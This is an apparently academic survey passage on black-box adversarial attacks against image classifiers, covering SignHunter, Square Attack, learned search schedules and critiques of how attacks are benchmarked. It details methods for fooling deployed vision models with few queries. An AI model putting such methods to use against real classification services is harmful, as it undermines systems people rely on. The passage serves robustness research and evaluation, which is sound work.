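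SignHunter starts with an arbitrary sign vector and flips every sign. It keeps the flip if the loss is no higher than before and undoes it otherwise. It then does the same with the first half of the vector, the second half, each quarter in turn, and so on down to single signs.

The table shows this for a row of eight pixels with a linear margin loss and $\epsilon = 0.05$. The slopes, which the attacker doesn't know, are 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, −0.9, −0.4, −0.6 and 0.3.

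| Query | Pixels flipped | Signs sent | Change in margin from original | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | + + + + + + + + | +0.05 | start |
| 2 | 1–8 | − − − − − − − − | −0.05 | keep |
| 3 | 1–4 | + + + + − − − − | +0.21 | undo |
| 4 | 5–8 | − − − − + + + + | −0.21 | keep |
| 5 | 1–2 | + + − − + + + + | −0.07 | undo |
| 6 | 3–4 | − − + + + + + + | −0.09 | undo |
| 7 | 5–6 | − − − − − − + + | −0.08 | undo |
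| 8 | 7–8 | − − − − + + − − | −0.18 | undo |
| 9–15 | 1 to 7, one at a time | one sign changed | −0.12 to −0.17 | undo |
| 16 | 8 | − − − − + + + − | −0.24 | keep |

After four queries, seven of the eight signs are right and the margin has fallen by 0.21 out of a possible 0.24. If the margin started at 0.18, the attack has already succeeded. Whether flipping a block lowers the margin depends on the combined effect of its pixels, and pixels with steeper slopes contribute more. In query 4, the opposite sign was right for pixel 8, but the other three pixels in its half had a larger combined effect.

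If the margin started at 0.22, the attack would need all eight signs and would take 16 queries to find them, compared with nine for flipping the pixels one by one. Starting with large blocks helps in the early queries, and it helps more on larger images. Suppose each pixel in the example were replaced by 1,000 pixels, each with a thousandth of the original slope. SignHunter would still lower the margin by 0.21 on its fourth query, whereas an attacker flipping one pixel at a time would need about 3,400 queries to lower it by 0.18.

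### The query bound

For $n$ values, a complete pass takes at most

$$2^{\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1}$$

queries, or 16 for eight pixels. By then SignHunter has tested every value on its own, so if the loss is close to linear across the box, it has found the sign of every slope. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly conclude that it does at least as well as FGSM, without access to the gradient.

This guarantee matters little for large images. For Inception-v3 the bound is about a million queries, a hundred times the usual budget. The one-by-one method needs fewer, 268,204, but that is still far over budget. SignHunter works within the budget because an attack can succeed with many signs still wrong, as the partial-sign experiment in *Prior Convictions* had shown.

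On small images, the attack can finish a pass without success. It then starts again from the best image found, but because the step length is still $\epsilon$, a flip can only move a value from its limit back to its original level. Reaching the opposite limit would take a step of $2\epsilon$, which Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly suggest as an improvement.

The SignHunter paper states that the method uses no prior knowledge about images. However, each block consists of consecutive values, which are often neighbouring pixels, so the method probably benefits from neighbouring slopes being similar, which the bandit attack exploits with its tiles. The paper also raises the question of whether blocks that follow the content of the picture would work better than blocks of equal size. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) takes up this idea by dividing the image according to its content.

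### Results for SignHunter

The original tests were untargeted, with 1,000 images from each dataset and up to 10,000 queries per image. Each cell gives the failure rate and the mean number of queries per successful attack.

| Images | Bound | NES | Bandit attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.3 | 63%, 235 | 68%, 328 | 0%, 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.047 | 37%, 313 | 95%, 432 | 7%, 121 |
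| ImageNet | L-infinity, 0.05 | 26%, 1,536 | 7%, 1,010 | 2%, 579 |
| MNIST | L2, 3 | 63%, 361 | 59%, 673 | 4%, 1,064 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 67%, 497 | 39%, 1,202 | 21%, 692 |
| ImageNet | L2, 5 | 42%, 1,394 | 11%, 1,636 | 23%, 1,986 |

In the published version of *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2020) describe SignHunter as 3.8 times less failure-prone than the best combination of earlier attacks. They add up the lowest rival failure rate in each of the six settings and divide the total by SignHunter's. More than half of the rivals' total comes from MNIST, and without MNIST the factor is 1.8. The rivals may also have been poorly tuned, since Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned them on an artificial loss function and not on the classifiers. The bandit attack's 95% failure rate on CIFAR-10 is hard to explain otherwise.

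SignHunter also did well against an ImageNet network trained to resist examples transferred from surrogates. With a bound of 0.0625, the attack raised the network's error rate from 27% to 41% after 20 queries per image and to 91% after 1,000.

More recently, Dashtbani and colleagues ran SignHunter with a bound of 0.05 on an undefended ResNet-50. It succeeded on every photograph and used an average of 314 queries.

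### Why sign search does poorly under L2

Under an L-infinity bound, an attack can change an unimportant background pixel by the full amount without reducing how much it can change the other pixels. An L2 bound limits the combined size of all the changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others.

SignHunter always divides this budget equally, so each value changes by $\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$. NES and the bandit attack can make larger changes where the slopes are steeper.

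For a linear loss with gradient $g$ over $d$ pixels, the best L2 perturbation of size $\epsilon$ lowers the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, while dividing the budget equally among the pixels, with every sign correct, lowers it by $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|/\sqrt{d}$. The second reduction is about 80% of the first if the entries of $g$ are normally distributed, but much less if a few pixels matter far more than the rest.

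In the eight-pixel example, changing every pixel by 0.05 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.141. With all the signs correct, it lowers the margin by 0.24, almost as much as the 0.25 from the best perturbation of that norm. If one pixel instead has a slope of 4.1 and the other seven have slopes of 0.1, correct signs still lower the margin by 0.24, but changing only the steep pixel, by 0.141, lowers it by 0.58.

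Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that successful L2 perturbations tend to concentrate large changes on some pixels. They also found an extreme case of SignHunter's weakness on an MNIST network trained to resist L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. With an L2 bound of 2.5, SignHunter left the network with 94.9% robust accuracy, while Square Attack, which can place its changes anywhere in the image, reduced it to 2.4%. An L2 perturbation of 2.5 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each pixel by only 0.09, well within the range that the network was trained to resist.

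## Square Attack and random search

Parsimonious and SignHunter search over signs in blocks on a fixed grid. Square Attack also changes almost every value by the full L-infinity allowance, but it does so in randomly chosen squares that can lie anywhere in the image. Andriushchenko and colleagues built it on plain random search, which they trace to a 1963 paper by Rastrigin. *BlackboxBench* ranks Square Attack best among the random-search attacks it tested.

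### Stripes, then squares

The attack starts by covering the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, it raises or lowers all the red values by the full bound $\epsilon$, choosing the direction at random, and does the same for green and blue. If the classifier still gets the image right, the attack repeats these steps:

1. Look up the current width $h$ in a fixed schedule.
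2. Pick a random position for an $h \times h$ square inside the picture.
3. For each colour channel, pick plus or minus at random, and set every value in the square to its original level plus or minus $\epsilon$.
4. Query the result. Keep it if the margin loss is lower than the best so far, and otherwise go back to the previous image.

Under a bound of 0.05, a red value that was 0.40 in the photograph is always either 0.35 or 0.45 during the attack. A later square can switch it back, whereas SimBA does not undo its steps.

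A square 50 pixels wide fits into a 224 × 224 image in 175 × 175 positions and can take eight colours, so there are 245,000 possible proposals. The Parsimonious attack starts with a grid of 192 candidate blocks.

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the margin loss wasted queries. They suspect that the target's strongest rival keeps changing, so that successive changes to the image tend to cancel out. Their targeted version instead minimizes

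$$-f_t(x) + \log \sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}$$

which involves the scores of all the classes at once.

### The shrinking schedule

The schedule sets the share $p$ of the picture that a square covers. The width is the whole number closest to $\sqrt{p\,w^2}$ for a picture $w$ pixels wide. On ImageNet $p$ starts at 0.05, and with a budget of 10,000 queries the attack halves it eight times. For a 224-pixel picture this gives:

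| Queries made | Width of square | Share of picture |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 50 | 5% |
| 10 to 50 | 35 | 2.5% |
| 50 to 200 | 25 | 1.3% |
| 200 to 1,000 | 18 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 13 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 9 | 0.16% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 3 | 0.02% |

Most attacks on undefended networks end in the first few rows of this table. With a bound of 0.05, the median attack on ResNet-50 took 11 queries. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the photographs. The narrower squares matter when the bound is tight. At 4/255, or about 0.016, the median on ResNet-50 rose to 213 queries and the mean to 652.

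The starting share is the attack's only free setting. On ResNet-50, the attack averaged fewer than 140 queries and never failed with any value from 0.0125 to 0.4. Small images need larger squares, so Andriushchenko and colleagues started at 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and as high as 0.8 on MNIST. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) tested changing several squares per query on three ImageNet networks and found that this raised the number of queries with little or no effect on the failure rate.

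### Moving the perturbation under an L2 bound

Under an L2 bound, an attacker who has used the whole allowance can strengthen one place only by weakening another. The L2 version of Square Attack picks two random windows of the same width, erases the perturbation in one and spends what this frees in the other. In each colour channel, the receiving window ends up with a perturbation of length

$$\sqrt{\|\nu_{W_1 \cup W_2}\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\epsilon^2 - \|\nu\|_2^2\big)}$$

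where $\nu$ is the current perturbation and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the windows. The second term reclaims any allowance lost when the attack clipped values at 0 or 1. If the perturbation has length 0.6 in the receiving window and 0.8 in the other, the windows don't overlap and nothing is left to reclaim, the receiving window gets $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1$ and the other gets zero. The total length stays the same.

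The attack blends the receiving window's existing contents with a pattern rather than filling the window with a flat colour. The pattern has two adjoining halves, one positive and one negative, each strongest at its centre and fading towards its edges. It imitates successful L2 perturbations, which are concentrated in a few places. The first image is a 5 × 5 grid of these patterns, and the windows start at about 71 pixels wide.

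On ResNet-50 with a bound of 5, this version failed on 0.7% of the photographs and averaged 616 queries. A pattern with one centre did almost as well, averaging 650 queries. Giving each pixel in the pattern its own random sign raised the average to 1,050 queries and the failure rate to 3.3%. The starting image mattered little, as three alternatives averaged between 655 and 696 queries.

### Why squares?

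Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the shape by the way convolutional networks read an image. The first layer of such a network slides small filters across the picture. At each position, a filter with $s \times s$ weights multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. If the attacker changes some pixels by at most $\epsilon$, the filter's output changes by at most

$$\epsilon \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|$$

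where the sum covers only the weights that lie over changed pixels. The attacker doesn't know the weights. The limit is highest wherever the whole filter fits inside the changed area, so the best shape for a given number of pixels is the one that contains the most filter positions. A rectangle of $a \times b$ pixels contains

$$(a - s + 1)(b - s + 1)$$

of them, and for a fixed area this is largest when the rectangle is a square. With 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle 14, a 3 × 12 rectangle 10 and a 2 × 18 rectangle none. Scattered pixels contain none either.

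This argument favors squares over scattered pixels much more strongly than over rectangles. ResNet-50's first layer has 7 × 7 filters, which fit inside a 50 × 50 square at 1,936 positions. They fit inside a 25 × 100 rectangle of the same area at 1,786 positions, only 8% fewer.

The argument also concerns the largest possible change, which Square Attack rarely achieves. Achieving it would require the sign of each pixel's change to match the sign of the filter weight applied to it, but within each square the attack changes all the pixels in a colour channel in the same direction. An edge-detecting filter has positive and negative weights that nearly cancel, so it responds to a flat square only along the border.

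The similarity of slopes at neighbouring pixels explains the flat colour better. Suppose the loss has the same slope $g$ at every pixel of a square $h$ pixels wide, in one colour channel. Flipping all the pixels in the same direction changes the loss by $2\epsilon h^2 g$. If each pixel instead gets an independent random sign, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is about $1.6\,\epsilon h g$. For a square 50 pixels wide, the flat colour changes the loss about 60 times as much. Andriushchenko and colleagues make a version of this argument in their supplement.

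### Taking the attack apart

They also tested versions of the attack with parts replaced on ResNet-50, using 1,000 photographs and a bound of 0.05. Every version succeeded on every photograph, so only the query counts differ.

| Pixels changed | Random signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per value | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per value | Random | 393 | 132 |
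| Scattered | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One in all | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

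Switching from scattered pixels to squares cut the mean number of queries from 401 to 153, and sharing one sign across each channel cut it from 401 to 339. If the two savings were independent, combining them would cut the mean to about 130, but the full method needed only 73. A shared sign helps most when the pixels that share it have similar slopes, which is true of neighbouring pixels but not scattered ones.

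The row for rectangles is weaker evidence for the filter argument than it looks. Andriushchenko and colleagues drew the two side lengths independently from an exponential distribution, so the rectangles had the intended area on average, but more than half covered less than half that area. Some of the gap between 93 and 73 queries may therefore come from the varying area rather than the shape. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the mean typically varied by only about 2 queries across ten runs of the full attack with different random seeds.

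The stripes mainly speed up the easy cases. Compared with a random start, they more than halved the median number of queries for square updates but lowered the mean by only a fifth. For updates to scattered pixels, they cut the median from 132 to 48 but slightly raised the mean.

### A convergence proof for a slower attack

Random search can be shown to make progress under certain conditions. Let $g$ be the loss, and suppose its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$. A proposal $\delta$ then changes the loss by at most $\nabla g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$. Because the search rejects any change that doesn't lower the loss, and the proposals average to zero, the expected fall per step is at least

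$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|\nabla g \cdot \delta| - \tfrac{L}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The proof needs two assumptions about the proposals, with a step size $\gamma_t$ and positive constants $C$ and $\tilde{C}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\delta_t\|_2^2 \le \gamma_t^2 C \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}|\delta_t \cdot v| \ge \tilde{C}\gamma_t\|v\|_2 \ \text{ for every direction } v$$

In words, the proposals must not be too long, and no direction may be invisible to them. With $\gamma_t = \gamma/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, the result is

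$$\min_{t \le T}\, \mathbb{E}\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2 \le \frac{2}{\gamma\tilde{C}\sqrt{T}}\left(g(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1}) + \frac{\gamma^2 C L}{2}\right)$$

so a long enough search reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat.

Square Attack's own proposals violate the second assumption. If the gradient alternated between 1 and −1 like a checkerboard, a flat square of even width would cover equal numbers of both, and the slope along it would be zero at any position. (The supplement's formula for this gradient has the exponent $kl$, which should be $k + l$ to produce a checkerboard.) The assumption holds for squares in which every value has its own random sign, but that version needed 153 queries in the ablation, twice as many as the flat squares, which lack the guarantee. Real gradients don't resemble checkerboards, so the attack loses little by ignoring such directions.

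Even for the slower version, the theorem applies only to an idealized search with a smooth loss, no perturbation bound, and steps that get smaller as the planned run gets longer. A point where the loss is flat also may not be an adversarial example.

### Squares on vision transformers

The filter argument is about convolutional networks. To test how far it applies, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack on three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels. The attack succeeded on every photograph, and the mean number of queries ranged from 48 to 86 across the networks. But the argument describes the first layer, where these networks use ordinary filters, and their dilated filters are in later layers.

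A vision transformer is a harder test. ViT-B/16 cuts the picture into 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide, and applies the same set of weights to every patch. This amounts to a 16 × 16 filter that moves 16 pixels at a time, so its positions never overlap. An $a \times b$ rectangle at a random position contains about

$$\frac{(a - 15)(b - 15)}{256}$$

whole patches on average, provided both sides are at least 16. This is the earlier formula with $s = 16$, divided by 256, so squares remain the best rectangles. What changes is how soon they become too small. A 50-pixel square contains 4.8 whole patches on average and a 25-pixel square 0.4. After 1,000 queries the squares are narrower than a patch and contain none.

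*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) placed 16 × 16 adversarial patches on images for DeiT-S, another transformer. Patches that exactly covered one cell of the model's patch grid raised the loss much more than patches that covered a quarter of each of four cells, though both kinds fooled the network on every image. Aligning Square Attack's squares with the grid might therefore save queries on a transformer.

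The attack works well on transformers even without this. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports the accuracy left on ImageNet when there is no defence:

| Network | Type | No attack | Square Attack, 1,000 queries | Square Attack, 10,000 queries | NES, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 80.4% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 36.2% |
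| VGG19 | Convolutional | 74.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| DeiT | Transformer | 82.0% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 46.7% |
| ViT | Transformer | 79.2% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 45.7% |

Square Attack needed slightly more queries to fool the transformers, but NES, which uses no squares, also needed more. BlackboxBench likewise found ViT-B/16 harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 for most methods, and the same was true of ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network. The extra queries are therefore probably due more to how these networks classify images in general than to a mismatch between squares and patches.

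Square Attack's striped starting image may work less well on vision transformers than on convolutional networks. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, ran the attack on 1,000 photographs each for Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16. The means were similar, at 221 and 204 queries, but the median was 31 on Inception-v3 and 102 on ViT-B/16. They attribute the difference to the starting image, which Andriushchenko and colleagues had chosen because convolutional networks are sensitive to it. The ablation on ResNet-50 fits this explanation, since removing the stripes also raised the median far more than the mean. But Krone and colleagues didn't try another starting image on the transformer, so the explanation is still a guess.

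### Learning the schedule

The schedule of square sizes is tuned by hand and scales with the query budget, so the attacker has to fix the budget in advance. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks for testing robustness. AutoAttack runs Square Attack with 5,000 queries but uses a different schedule, in which the squares start at 80% of the image and shrink as if the budget were 10,000 queries.

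Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, replaced both schedules with a learned one. Their Meta Square Attack uses two tiny neural networks, one to choose the next square's width and one to choose its colour. The inputs are the number of queries so far and how often recent proposals lowered the margin. The colour network tracks this success rate for each of the eight colours separately.

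Yatsura and colleagues trained both networks on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, using its exact gradients to reward proposals that immediately raised its loss. Once trained, the attack needs only scores. They compared it with whichever of the two manual schedules did better on 16 other robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attack lowered measured robust accuracy by a further 4.3 percentage points on average with 500 queries, 3.9 with 1,000, 1.6 with 2,500 and 0.4 with 5,000. The advantage shrinks with more queries because a good schedule mostly speeds up the attack.

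The learned rules also worked on ImageNet, which has larger images and a hundred times as many classes. With 500 queries, they reduced an undefended ResNet-50's accuracy to 2.9%, compared with 8.8% for the original schedule. In targeted attacks with 5,000 queries, they reduced the share of images on which the attack failed from 34.4% to 12.1%. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of the learned rules, because the original attack used a starting size that Andriushchenko and colleagues had chosen for a budget of 100,000 queries. On Inception-v3, the original schedule was slightly better in untargeted attacks with 2,500 queries or more.

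The width network shrinks the squares over time, as the manual schedules do, but more slowly while many proposals are succeeding. This makes sense because finer changes are unnecessary while coarse ones still help. In one test, the colour network chose black and white, which move all three channels in the same direction, about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% for a uniform choice. This preference is useful only in moderation, since using only black and white squares raised the mean number of queries from 73 to 129 in the ResNet-50 ablation. Most of the improvement came from the widths. On one robust classifier with 500 queries, learned widths lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 76.9%, and learned colours added nothing.

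### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks mostly replace the simple rule for accepting or rejecting a square. Krone and colleagues' attack, *RIBA*, trains a small network for each photograph to predict the log margin from the perturbation. It then adjusts a distribution of perturbations to favor those the network predicts will do well, sends one sample to the classifier and adds the result to the training data. This lets it learn from failed attempts, whereas Square Attack keeps no information from rejected squares.

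This seems to help most when an attack needs many queries. On Inception-v3, *RIBA*'s median was 66 queries, about twice Square Attack's, but on the hardest 5% of photographs it averaged 2,069 queries to Square Attack's 2,779. On ViT-B/16 the pattern reversed, and *RIBA* had a lower median (79 against 102) but a higher mean (311 against 204). Against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, *RIBA* did better on both measures, averaging 107 queries to Square Attack's 147. Krone and colleagues had tuned *RIBA* on that network, while Square Attack ran with its suggested settings.

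*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) describes an attack that keeps 50 candidate perturbations and moves them towards an average that favours the most successful. It tests the attack in five search spaces, one of which uses square-shaped changes. With low-resolution perturbations, another of the five, the attack averaged 250 queries on ResNet-50 at a bound of 0.05, compared with 1,044 for NES. The 250 queries are still more than three times the number Andriushchenko and colleagues reported for Square Attack.

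Square Attack is a poor choice for an attacker who wants the smallest perturbation, because it uses the maximum allowed perturbation from its first query. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), Square Attack fooled the classifier on all 100 images from each of three datasets. The paper's own method, which smooths the loss, matched this success rate on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with much smaller perturbations, but succeeded less often on ImageNet.

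Random search is also used in attacks that limit the number of pixels changed rather than the size of each change. Patch-RS, for example, uses it to search for a single small patch. *STROKE* (2026) uses Patch-RS as a baseline for a new score-based attack that changes about 2% of the pixels. The new attack reaches high success rates within a few thousand queries on three convolutional networks and three transformers, but the main comparison takes the Patch-RS results from an earlier paper instead of rerunning Patch-RS under matched conditions.

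## Query counts measured side by side

Most query counts given so far come from papers that introduced an attack and chose the networks, images and settings of rival attacks for the comparison. A fair test keeps the network, images, perturbation bound and query budget the same and changes only the attack. The test in the 2020 Square Attack paper comes close to this. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs on Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, allowed up to 10,000 queries per photograph, and counted any wrong class as a success.

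The comparison includes new runs of the bandit attack, SignHunter and SimBA-DCT, with the settings that each attack's creators suggest. The figures for Parsimonious and DFO are copied from published results. DFO, introduced in 2019, uses evolution strategies to set the values of square tiles, and has a continuous and a discrete version.

### Results under an L-infinity bound

Each cell gives the failure rate and the mean and median number of queries for a bound of 0.05. The mean and median cover successful attacks only.

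| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit attack | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 2.0%, 394, 36 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5%, 722, 237 | – | – |
| DFO, continuous | 0.8%, 630, 259 | 0.0%, 270, 143 | 0.1%, 219, 107 |
| DFO, discrete | 2.3%, 424, 20 | 1.2%, 417, 20 | 0.5%, 211, 2 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471, 95 | 0.1%, 129, 39 | 0.3%, 95, 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |

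Square Attack has the lowest mean query count on every network, and no attack fails less often. On Inception-v3, the discrete version of DFO has a slightly lower median, at 20 queries, but it needs far more on difficult images, so its mean is twice Square Attack's and it fails almost eight times as often.

Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. *BlackboxBench* repeated its tests on five random sets of 1,000 photographs, one per class, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

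Errors in the code can matter more. The published bandit code selected the photographs to attack without standardizing their pixel values, although the networks had been trained on standardized images. After fixing this, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured a failure rate of 2.0% on VGG-16 instead of the reported 8.4%. Under an L2 bound of 5, the failure rate on Inception-v3 was 9.8% instead of 15.5%.

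### Why a mean over successes misleads

The results for the L2 bound of 5 have the same format.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit attack | 9.8%, 1,486, 660 | 6.8%, 939, 392 | 10.2%, 511, 196 |
| SimBA-DCT | 35.5%, 651, 564 | 12.7%, 582, 467 | 7.9%, 452, 360 |
| Square Attack | 7.1%, 1,100, 385 | 0.7%, 616, 170 | 0.8%, 377, 109 |

On the photographs where all three attacks succeeded against Inception-v3, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647. Their overall means were 1,100 and 651, but SimBA-DCT's mean excludes the photographs on which it failed, which were more than a third of the total. Limiting the comparison to shared successes also reverses the order on ResNet-50, where Square Attack averaged 287 queries and SimBA-DCT 563.

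SimBA-DCT succeeded on 64.5% of the photographs, so the shared set can't be larger than that. If the shared set was about that size, Square Attack averaged roughly 2,800 queries on its other successes. Those other photographs raise Square Attack's mean only because it succeeded on them.

*BlackboxBench* found that some photographs resist every attack or take all of them many queries. This makes the bias larger than it would be if different photographs were difficult for each attack. In plots of the regions of images that ResNet-50 assigns to each class, the difficult photographs lay far from the borders of their region, while the easy ones were near a border or surrounded by small fragments of other classes.

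Comparing attacks on shared successes removes the bias, but it also discards the photographs that only the better attack can handle. Another option is to count a failed run as using the whole budget, much as Huang and Zhang did in their tests of TREMBA. With failure rate $f$, mean over successes $m$ and budget $B$, the adjusted mean is

$$\bar{q} = (1-f)\,m + f B$$

For the L2 attacks on Inception-v3, this gives 1,732 queries for Square Attack, 2,320 for the bandit attack and 3,970 for SimBA-DCT. The last figure somewhat overstates the queries SimBA-DCT needs, because in this test the attack makes no further progress once its perturbation reaches the bound. An attacker could stop there and save the remaining queries.

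*BlackboxBench* divides the mean query count by the success rate when it compares how hard networks are to attack. That correction is too weak to remove the bias. It would give 1,009 for SimBA-DCT and 1,184 for Square Attack, which still puts SimBA-DCT ahead.

### Small query budgets

An attacker who pays for each query, or fears detection, may stop long before 10,000 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also compared success rates over the first 200. They included BayesAttack, which chooses each query using a statistical model of the loss and is competitive mainly when queries are few. Under the L-infinity bound, Square Attack's success rate was about 20% higher than BayesAttack's on every network. The discrete version of DFO did about as well as BayesAttack. The figures for BayesAttack and DFO came from their creators, who used other samples of photographs, so small differences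 between them mean little.

On Inception-v3, Square Attack's lead was widest between 100 and 1,000 queries, when its success rate was more than 10% above every other attack's. With 10,000 queries, most of the attacks succeed on nearly every photograph and differ only in how many queries they need. Under the L2 bound, Square Attack's lead over the bandit attack and SimBA-DCT was also largest at small query budgets.

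### Targeted goals

The order changes when the attacker needs a particular wrong class. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on Inception-v3 with randomly chosen target classes, an L-infinity bound of 0.05 and a limit of 100,000 queries. Square Attack averaged 4,584 queries and Parsimonious averaged 7,184, and neither ever failed. SignHunter, which had needed fewer queries than Parsimonious in the untargeted test, averaged 8,814, though that figure comes from only 100 photographs. The bandit attack averaged 25,341 and failed on 7.5% of images.

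Under the L2 bound of 5, with 60,000 queries and 200 photographs, Square Attack failed most often:

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, successes | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit attack | 24.5% | 20,489 | 30,169 |
| SimBA-DCT | 25.5% | 30,576 | 38,079 |
| Square Attack | 33.5% | 19,794 | 33,263 |

Square Attack ranks first by the mean over successes, and the bandit attack ranks first by the adjusted mean. The tuning favoured Square Attack and SimBA-DCT, because Andriushchenko and colleagues gave Square Attack a smaller starting square for targeted attacks and searched for a good SimBA step size, but left the bandit attack on its settings for untargeted attacks. The gap between Square Attack and the bandit attack is too small to show which is better with only 200 photographs.

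### Tighter and looser bounds

Perturbations are visible at a bound of 0.05 and imperceptible at 4/255 (about 0.016), but Square Attack needs many more queries at the smaller bound. Its median query count on VGG-16 rises from 1 to 115. On Inception-v3, its mean rises from 197 to 1,013 queries, and its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 5.4%.

*BlackboxBench* varied the L-infinity bound from 1/255 to 32/255. At the tightest bound, Square Attack succeeded on 31% of photographs and Parsimonious on 27%. At the loosest bound, every attack except NES, which reached 79%, succeeded on all of them, so success rate no longer distinguished most of the attacks.

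NES's 79% probably reflects its settings more than the method itself. In the 2026 tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, NES succeeded on 99.3% of ImageNet photographs at a bound of 0.05, less than half of 32/255, even though a tighter bound should make an attack harder. The bandit attack's creators had earlier reported that NES failed on 10.4% of photographs with the same network (ResNet-50), bound and budget. *BlackboxBench* takes its settings from the original papers where they give any, which is consistent but can leave an older attack poorly tuned for a new test.

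### Attackers with a surrogate

*BlackboxBench* ranks attacks that use a surrogate model above all others. In its untargeted L-infinity test on ResNet-50, the four attacks that reached high success rates fastest were P-RGF, BASES, CG-Attack and the newer MCG. Square Attack was the fastest of the random-search attacks, and SignHunter was the fastest of the gradient-estimation attacks.

The benchmark's text states that these four attacks lead at every perturbation bound, but its figures show an exception at 1/255, where MCG has the highest success rate, 31%, and Square Attack matches it without a surrogate.

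When an attack that has a surrogate outranks one that doesn't, the surrogate may also explain more of the difference than the attack does. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, argues that every attack in a comparison should have the same information. Tashiro and colleagues had reported that their attack ODS-RGF, which estimates the gradient along directions taken from surrogates, beat Square Attack. Suya, Suri and colleagues kept the original set-up but let Square Attack use the same four surrogates. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first tries images that fool the surrogates, then runs Square Attack on the photographs for which this fails.

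| Attack | Uses the four surrogates | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

Hybrid-Square needs less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. Most of the saving must come from images that transfer immediately. If the remaining images took the usual 2,317 queries each, they made up only about 5% of all images. Hybrid Batch Attacks had already started query attacks from images that fool local models before ODS-RGF appeared.

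The ranking of attacks also depends on how much score information the service returns. Square Attack leads among attacks that use every class's score, but that lead doesn't carry over to services that return only the top class and its score. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to such a service and ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. The adapted attack clearly beat the version of NES designed for this setting, but for most of the query range it lost to SignFlip, which uses only the label.

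Suya and colleagues found that the relative success rates of query attacks change when each attack gets the same running time, and they recommend reporting running time alongside query counts.

### Newer and adversarially trained networks

*BlackboxBench* found ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 under an L-infinity bound of 0.03 and a limit of 10,000 queries. It measured difficulty as the mean query count divided by the success rate, which gives failed attacks too little weight. Attacks fail more often on the newer networks, so the true gap is probably larger.

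Inception-v3, which dates from 2015, resisted the bandit attack, Parsimonious and AdvFlow about as well as the two newer networks, and sometimes better, so age alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to attack. It is also the hardest of the three networks in the Square Attack paper, so attacks tested only on ResNet-50 or VGG can look more efficient than those tested on Inception-v3.

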